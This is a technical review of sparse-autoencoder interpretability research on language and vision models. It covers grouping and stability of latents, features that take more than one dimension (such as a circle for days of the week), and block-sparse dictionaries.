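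Amplifying a group can produce the new answer simply because the group includes latents that directly promote it, such as "Say (Austin)" when the new answer is "Austin". Birardi and Paulo also tried seven combinations of groups for each pair and counted the pair as a success if any of them worked. The high success rates therefore do not show that the "Texas" group, for example, represents the state in the model's reasoning.

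They also compared automatic and hand-made groups by using each to try to change the answers for 49 other states to "Austin". The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the hand-made ones for 38. The hundreds of extra latents in the automatic groups raised the graph's scores considerably but made almost no difference in this test.

A fair causal test of a feature often requires removing a group of latents. If the general "S" latent is inactive on the word "short", the model can still tell that "short" starts with "S" after that latent is removed, so this result doesn't show that the latent is unimportant. Removing a group that includes the "short" latent would test the feature itself, though it would also remove everything else the "short" latent represents.

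Grouping can also hide steps in a computation. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they thought a latent represented any sum ending in 5, when it was specific to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The two kinds of latent have similar effects on the answer, but the model uses the more specific kind to compute the more general one, so grouping them would hide that step. Such mistakes are easy to catch in addition because researchers can test every pair of numbers. They can't test every relevant input for other groups, such as the many latents related to refusals.

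Grouping doesn't reduce the share of a computation that runs through reconstruction errors. In the earlier chain of two latents, 0.40 of the influence on the output came from error nodes, and grouping the two latents leaves that 0.40 unexplained. In the automatic Dallas graph, 0.47 of the influence runs through errors or latents outside the groups. Adding those latents to groups could explain some of it, but only a better dictionary could explain the part that runs through errors.

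### Stability across wordings

If latents behaved like independent labels, adding an adjective to a noun would add latents without removing any, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns, adding up to five adjectives to each in sentences such as "This is a yellow shovel." They calculated what share of the latents active on the noun without adjectives switched off on that same noun when adjectives were added. If latents 1, 2, 3 and 4 are active on "shovel" alone, and 1, 2, 5 and 6 are active on it after "yellow", the share lost is 50%.

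Bolik and colleagues found that adding an adjective to a noun changed the set of active latents far more than it would change people's idea of the object. Sufficiently wide SAEs trained on artificial data mostly kept the original latents when a second feature was added, so such large changes are not inevitable. Some latents may switch off because a more specific latent has absorbed their feature. The model may also represent the noun differently after processing the adjective, in which case the latents should change.

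A group will be more stable than its members if the latents that switch on have the same role as those that switch off. The adjective experiment does not test this, but it gives a reason to choose a group's members using varied sentences, since a group based only on bare nouns could miss latents that become active in longer phrases.

### Stability across training runs

Many latents do not recur when researchers retrain a dictionary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents had a close match in the reference after 5 million tokens of training, and 29% after 50 million. But even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference.

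The spaces that latents span seem to be more stable than the latents themselves. Ghosh and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues, who found that these spaces are similar even across different language models. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that latents that change with the random seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that do recur across seeds. Different training runs may produce the same subspace but divide it into different directions.

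This supports grouping, but larger sets are also more likely to match by chance. If two groups each span 500 random dimensions of a 1,000-dimensional space, projecting a typical direction from one group onto the other's span preserves about half of its squared length. A stable subspace also doesn't show that a named group, such as "say a capital", would recur. Researchers would have to test that by applying the same grouping rule to separately trained dictionaries and comparing the resulting groups.

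Matching latents one to one can also make dictionaries seem less similar than they are. Suppose one dictionary has a single latent and another splits it into four latents with the same direction, each carrying a quarter of its squared activity. By the measure that Suvorikova and colleagues use for joint activity, each of the four has a similarity of $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$ with the original. With a cutoff of 0.7, the original would have no match, although the four together reproduce it exactly. Their method can instead divide a latent's activity among several counterparts, and in this example it would assign a quarter to each.

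### The atomic-features theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that models have a fixed set of basic features, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them. They assume that every activation combines at most $K$ features from this set, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They then prove that any dictionary smaller than this set that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least $2K$ features at once. They also prove that, with the right sparsity, a dictionary too small to hold every feature will approximately recover the most common ones.

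For example, someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might invent one word for both, but would then need another word for a tree without a pavement. Separate words are more efficient when things appear in varied combinations.

The theory predicts that common features will persist as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. In the SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% had matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their latents. The overlap for principal component analysis, a simpler method, was mostly 0% and never more than 15%.

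The theory also predicts that a general feature lost to splitting will return in a large enough dictionary. Peng and colleagues looked at three hierarchies, such as places within larger places, and found that the two largest dictionary sizes recovered every level best. Some general features became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then easier again. Splitting may therefore be a temporary effect of having too few latents.

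These results are compatible with the instability found elsewhere. A core of 2,800 latents (70% of 4,000) is about 2% of a dictionary with 131,072, so most latents in the largest dictionaries could still vary between runs. Sparsity may also explain some of the disagreement. The theory requires a suitable number of active latents, and Shi and colleagues report that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded in a 2026 study that many common dictionaries allow too few. When too few are active, latents mix features that tend to occur together.

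The evidence for the theory comes from embeddings of whole texts, whereas the "during" test and most studies of absorption concern activity at single tokens inside a language model. The latents in Haiku's transcoder still became less general as it grew, even at sizes up to 30 million latents. If the theory applies there too, general latents should return in a larger transcoder or one with better-chosen sparsity.

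## Features that take more than one dimension

Some features may need a group of latents because no single direction can adequately represent all their values. The standard example is the day of the week. A single direction could store Monday to Sunday as the numbers 1 to 7, but Sunday and Monday would then be as far apart as possible. Arranging the days in a circle puts Sunday next to Monday, but requires two dimensions.

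### When a feature is irreducible

Any two directions span a plane, so we need a definition to tell a two-dimensional feature from two ordinary ones. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, treat a feature as a function that assigns one or more coordinates to every input on which it is active. They call the feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of these conditions:

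- The parts are independent, so $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$.
- The feature is a mixture, so on some inputs only $a$ varies while $b$ stays at zero, and the other inputs lie elsewhere.

A feature made up of latitude and longitude, for example, has independent parts. The breed of a dog is a mixture if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

The independence condition applies only to inputs on which the feature is active, so two features that always occur together still count as two if the value of one gives no information about the value of the other. The coordinates of points on a circle of radius 1 fail this condition. If the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0, and if the first is 0, the second must be 1 or −1. Rotating the axes does not make the coordinates independent, because a rotated circle is the same circle.

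Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations, and it is zero if the parts are independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. With the band they used, an evenly filled circle has a mixture index of about 22%. Seven exact points on a circle have an index of 29%, because a line can pass through two of them. Two equally common features that never occur together have an index of at least 50%.

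Their version of the superposition hypothesis replaces each feature's direction with a small subspace, so that $h \approx \sum_i V_i f_i$, where $f_i$ holds the coordinates of feature $i$ and the columns of $V_i$ span its subspace. The activation $h$ is still a sum of features, but some features have several dimensions.

### Days of the week as a circle

Engels and colleagues searched for multidimensional features by clustering the decoder directions of sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2. They reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time and scored each resulting cloud of points on two indices of whether it could be split into simpler features. The clusters for days, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles in calendar order, and ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combination of the two indices. The search found few other interpretable multidimensional features,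 and the researchers could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

A circle is convenient for calendar arithmetic because adding days becomes a rotation. Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day $\alpha$ at

$$c(\alpha) = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right).$$

Each extra day turns the point by 51.4 degrees. Saturday is at 257 degrees, and four more days add 206, which makes 463. Subtracting a full turn of 360 degrees leaves 103, the position of Wednesday.

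On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They did better on similar questions about months, answering 125 and 143 of 144 correctly. GPT-2 also represents days and months in circles, but it answered only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions correctly, so a model can have these circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

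To test whether the larger models use the circle, Engels and colleagues trained a linear map from the activation at the day's token to the matching point on a circle. They then moved the point to another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. Two dimensions therefore carry nearly all the information about the day that the later layers use. When they tried other points in the plane, Mistral's answer depended on the angle. At layer 8, the plane from the SAE cluster worked nearly as well as the trained one, putting the new answer ahead by 2.01 logits on average, compared with 2.58 for the trained plane.

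These interventions show that the models read the day from the circle, but they don't show that the models add by rotating it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B uses a general mechanism for addition instead. When asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then maps 14 to February. The features it uses for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal numbers, rather than every 12.

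### Whether anything lies between the days

A circle through the seven days of the week also suggests that the positions between days mean something. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle.

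The shift also appeared with clock times, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change outside the plane, along the direction that separates late from early, moved the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day almost entirely outside the circle.

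Uncertainty about the day did not fill the gaps either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near one day's angle but moved inwards. When the two days were equally likely, its radius was 21–27% smaller than when the sentence named one day with certainty. In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from shifts that the preceding text would have caused for any day. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted these shifts, seven distinct clusters remained.

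The result weakens the case against ordinary dictionaries, because seven latents, one for each day, would describe seven separate states well. The plane remains just as useful, since seven points on a circle still need two dimensions. Days are discrete, so colours or temperatures might behave differently.

### Covering a circle with single directions

A truly continuous circle is harder for a dictionary of single directions. Suppose $N$ latents have evenly spaced directions in the plane, and only the nearest one is active at each point. A point at an angle $\varphi$ from the nearest direction then has a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$. Averaging over the circle gives

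$$\text{FVU} = \frac12 - \frac{N}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{N}.$$

| Latents | Arc that each covers | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 18% |
| 8 | 45° | 5.0% |
| 16 | 22.5° | 1.3% |
| 32 | 11.25° | 0.3% |

This is called tiling. Two latents with perpendicular directions could reproduce every point exactly if they could take negative values, but most points would then need both to be active. A point halfway between the two directions would have an L1 penalty of 1.41, compared with 1 if a single latent pointed straight at it. The penalty therefore favours tiling, for the same reason that it favours absorption.

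The problem gets much worse in more dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi, in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that if a feature has $d$ dimensions and only $k < d$ latents may be active on it, then reconstructing it to within an error $\varepsilon$ takes at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

latents, where $t$ is the feature's strength and $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a circle with one active latent, halving the error doubles this minimum. For a feature with 16 dimensions, it multiplies the minimum by about 33,000 with one active latent and by 8 with four. With 16 active latents, a fixed set of 16 is enough. The theorem assumes that the feature's values fill a region of its subspace, which seven separate points do not.

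### Whether tiling crowds out rare features

Each latent that covers part of a circle is unavailable for some other feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model this as a problem of allocating a fixed number of latents. (A feature manifold is a curve or surface along which a feature varies.) If feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, the SAE minimises

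$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

An ordinary feature needs one latent and gains nothing from a second. If all features are like this, an SAE with $N$ latents learns the $N$ most common ones. A manifold, however, can keep benefiting from more latents. Suppose a circular feature is active on 1% of tokens, and its loss with $n$ latents is $1/\sqrt n$. Going from 1,000 latents to 1,001 lowers the average loss by about 0.00000016. Learning a new feature that occurs on one token in ten million would lower it by at most 0.0000001, so the SAE does better to add another latent to the circle.

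In the general model, feature frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of latents assigned to it. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to its dictionary size $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a dictionary 100 times larger finds about 32 times as many features. In one simulation, a single very common manifold took up most of the capacity, and a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

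Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real SAEs, because nobody knows the true frequencies of features or the shapes of most manifolds. One of their experiments suggests it may not. When the points on a toy manifold also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs did not tile it, and extra latents soon stopped helping. The days of the week do vary in this way, because uncertainty changes the radius. Engels and colleagues found that the radius of GPT-2's circles also varies with a separate intensity direction. The simulation therefore shows a possible cause of missing features, but we don't know how many it explains.

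### Capture, tiling and dilution in a language model

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined how real SAEs divide up such features. By their definition, an SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed set of latents $S^*$, no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, reconstructs every point on it:

$$\Bigl\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S^*} z_i(x)\, d_i \Bigr\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ on the manifold.}$$

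Otherwise, the latents tile the manifold in one of two ways. In shattering, different parts of the manifold activate almost entirely different latents. In dilution, the sets of active latents overlap, but no small set is enough to represent the whole manifold.

On artificial data, SAEs came closest to capturing the manifolds with an intermediate number of active latents. With fewer, they shattered the manifolds, and with more, they activated many redundant latents at each point.

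Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19. For each manifold, they selected latents one by one and measured how well the set reconstructed it. The reconstructions kept improving as the number of latents grew well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, so these SAEs were in the dilution regime. Among the latents for years, some responded to the last digit and others indicated the decade. An experimenter who looked at only one last-digit latent would see it activate on 1953, 1963 and 1973, and could easily miss that it is part of a representation of time.

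### Recovering the groups afterwards

If the latents for a manifold are scattered across a dictionary, researchers have to work out which ones belong together. As with split features, they can't rely on similar decoder directions, because latents that capture a plane may be perpendicular, or on joint activity, because latents for different arcs are rarely active together.

Bhalla and colleagues therefore use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $s_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it is not. The model assigns each pattern of activity a probability

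$$p(s) \propto \prod_i e^{b_i s_i} \prod_{i<j} e^{J_{ij} s_i s_j}.$$

Here $b_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active overall, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct connection between latents $i$ and $j$ after accounting for the others. $J_{ij}$ is positive when the two tend to be active together, as in capture, and negative when they tend not to be, as with latents for different arcs. The method groups latents with strong connections of either sign.

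In a small test with nine latents, three for each of three manifolds, the Ising method's connections and a simpler measure of joint activity separated the groups most clearly, while similarity of decoder directions failed to separate them. Applied to a whole dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and also found one that tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. But two unrelated features that exclude each other would also have a negative connection. Bhalla and colleagues describe recovering groups after training as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the pattern.

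In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) used artificial data with 128 known features, half straight lines and half curved, to measure the effect of this blurring. A single SAE latent explained 36% of a feature's variance on average. Grouping latents by their activity raised this to 60% or 65%, depending on the method. When some features tended to occur together, the same methods reached only 41% and 59%.

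### Dictionaries whose unit is a subspace

Instead of reassembling the pieces, one can train a dictionary in which every unit has several dimensions from the start. In the version by Dalili and Mahdavi, the encoder calculates $r$ coordinates for each of $K$ groups and keeps the $s$ groups whose coordinate vectors are longest:

$$p_k = E_k h, \qquad a_k = \begin{cases} p_k & \text{if } \lVert p_k \rVert \text{ is among the } s \text{ largest,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \hat h = \sum_k D_k\, a_k.$$

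Suppose one group has the coordinates $(3, 4)$, with length 5, and another has $(4.5, 0)$, with length 4.5. If only one group can be active, the dictionary keeps both coordinates of the first. An ordinary TopK SAE with two active latents would keep the 4.5 and the 4 but drop the 3, splitting the first group. Each coordinate in an active group can vary freely, including below zero, so a point can move all the way around a circle without switching to another group.

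The training objective adds a penalty that discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need:

$$\frac1n \sum_{j} \lVert h_j - \hat h_j \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k \lVert D_k E_k \rVert_*.$$

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which falls when a group concentrates on fewer directions.

Dalili and Mahdavi tested the idea on artificial activations, each the sum of four features with between 1 and 16 dimensions. All dictionaries had 4,096 directions, and the penalty was switched off. The table shows how many latents or groups it took to account for 90% of a feature:

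| Dimensions of the feature | TopK, 64 active latents | TopK, 32 active latents | 4 active groups of width 16 | 4 active groups of width 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

A feature with 16 dimensions thus takes about 1.2 groups of width 16. That is about 19 directions, compared with 32 for TopK, so the advantage is far smaller than the number of units suggests. A one-dimensional feature takes a whole group of 16 directions, while TopK uses two. The figure of 646.8 also comes from a dictionary that largely failed, explaining only 47% of the variance within these features, whereas the groups of width 8 explained 83%.

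Other designs differ mainly in how they choose the active groups. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call them block-sparse featurizers and compare three. One has a free encoder and keeps the $k$ longest blocks. Another, the Grassmannian version, makes the directions within each block perpendicular and uses the same directions to encode and decode. The third shortens every block by a fixed amount $\theta$ and drops those that reach zero:

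$$z_g \;\to\; \max\!\left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\lVert z_g \rVert},\, 0\right) z_g.$$

For example, $\theta = 1$ shortens $(3, 4)$ to $(2.4, 3.2)$ without changing its direction. On artificial mixtures of known manifolds, single blocks explained 93–97% of a feature's variance, compared with 53% for an ordinary SAE.

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) use "group-sparse" in a different sense in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*. Their penalty encourages an image and its caption to activate the same latents, but each latent is still a single direction.

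Blocks can split features too. On their artificial data, Jerpelea and Ananthram found that blocks explained 77% of a feature's variance on average, whether or not features tended to occur together. Some features were divided between two blocks, but which ones varied with the random seed, and every feature had its own block in at least one of ten runs. Adding blocks did not help. A rule that makes overlapping blocks compete for the same feature raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90%. Three-dimensional blocks also sometimes merged two or three separate one-dimensional features.

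### Results on real models

Direct evidence that these dictionaries recover the right subspaces comes only from artificial data, because nobody knows the true subspaces of a real network. Tests on real models therefore have to be indirect. Dalili and Mahdavi compared their dictionary with three types of SAE on GPT-2. All four had 24,576 directions and about 120 active coordinates per token, which the new dictionary had to arrange as 20 groups of six.

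| Measure | Groups of six | Best SAE on this measure |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered (zero-ablation baseline) | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Mean absorption, first letters | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Mean absorption, families such as weekdays or colours | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Automated interpretability | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The groups halved absorption, but they left about four times as much of the loss unrecovered (1.3% compared with 0.3%). Their advantage on first letters also depended on sparsity, and with 60 active coordinates one type of SAE did slightly better than the groups.

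The test of identifying a member of a family, such as which weekday a text mentions, is biased towards groups. The classifier used either one group or up to six SAE latents, but a latent qualified only if it was active on at least half of the family's examples. This rule excludes a latent that responds only to "Monday", even though it would identify that day perfectly. The group's score of 86.2% shows that a single group holds the information, but the comparison does not show that an SAE lacks it.

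An intervention on Mistral 7B gives better evidence that the model uses these groups. Given "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on", the model normally repeats the day. On the corresponding prompts for months, removing the month group's subspace from the activation lowered the probability of any month name from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing another group's subspace or a random one left it at 84.7% or more. On prompts where a month was unlikely, adding the month group's direction raised the probability from 5.6% to 78.7%, while the controls reached at most 8.3%. The test counts any month as a success, so it measures whether the model predicts a month but not whether the position on the circle affects which month it predicts.

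The results for block-sparse featurizers come from vision models. In InceptionV1, neurons and SAE latents each detect curves over a narrow range of orientations, while one block found by Fel and colleagues covers the whole range. Another block, in DINOv3, tracks how brightly a scene is lit. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses objects in the images to guide the training of such blocks, and reports more coherent groups than three comparable methods. But when Jerpelea and Ananthram trained blocks on DINOv3 and another vision model, most features were still spread over several blocks, and they had to ablate many blocks at once to see an effect.

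### Whether the extra freedom explains the fit

A plane contains every direction within it, so it will always fit at least as well as any one of them. Subspaces might therefore do better merely because they have more freedom, but whether they have more depends on what the comparison holds fixed. One active group has more freedom than one active latent. If the number of active coordinates is the same, however, the SAE has more freedom, since any 120 of its latents can be active together, while those in the grouped dictionary must be active in sets of six. This may explain why the SAEs preserved the loss better on GPT-2. The grouped dictionary's lower absorption can't come from having more directions, because both dictionaries had the same number. But absorption does depend on the width of the groups. With groups of two, it rose from 23.9% to 43.4% for families, close to the best SAE's.

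Fel and colleagues address the objection by counting the bits needed to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. The total covers which blocks are active, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary itself. If 10 of 1,000 blocks of width 3 are active, identifying them takes $\log_2\binom{1000}{10}$, or 78 bits, while identifying 30 of 3,000 separate latents takes 239 bits. Both descriptions also need 30 coordinates. Wider blocks leave less error, but their extra coordinates add to the total.

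On DINOv3, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested, and blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest. When blocks could use up to 16 dimensions, they still used only about three on average. If the blocks' extra freedom were the whole explanation, the widest blocks should have given the shortest descriptions. This is good evidence that this vision model's activity has multidimensional structure, but Fel and colleagues did not run the test on a language model. A short description also doesn't prove that a block is one irreducible feature, because two independent features that usually occur together would have a shorter description as a block too.

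Groups also do not reliably shrink to the number of dimensions their features need. In another artificial test by Dalili and Mahdavi, groups of width 10 that represented one-dimensional features used an average of 7.1 dimensions without the penalty and 4.2 with it.

### Naming a wide block

Wide groups are also harder to describe, as the lower interpretability score on GPT-2 suggests. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its six dimensions. The label "words about time" describes when the group is active, but not what its coordinates mean. A word is not normally both a day and a month, so the group may be a mixture of several features under the definition used by Engels and colleagues.

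Fel and colleagues suggest first reading the length of a block's coordinate vector, which shows how strongly the feature is present, and then the position within the block, which shows the feature's value. The axes are arbitrary because rotating a block's coordinates and its directions together leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so training does not favour axes that a person could name. Fel and colleagues use the directions in which the block varies most, which makes the axes reproducible but not necessarily meaningful. If a block represents days as a circle, the useful coordinate is the angle, which no straight axis measures. Someone has to recognise the circle first, and Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that their interpretations often rely on such manual inspection.
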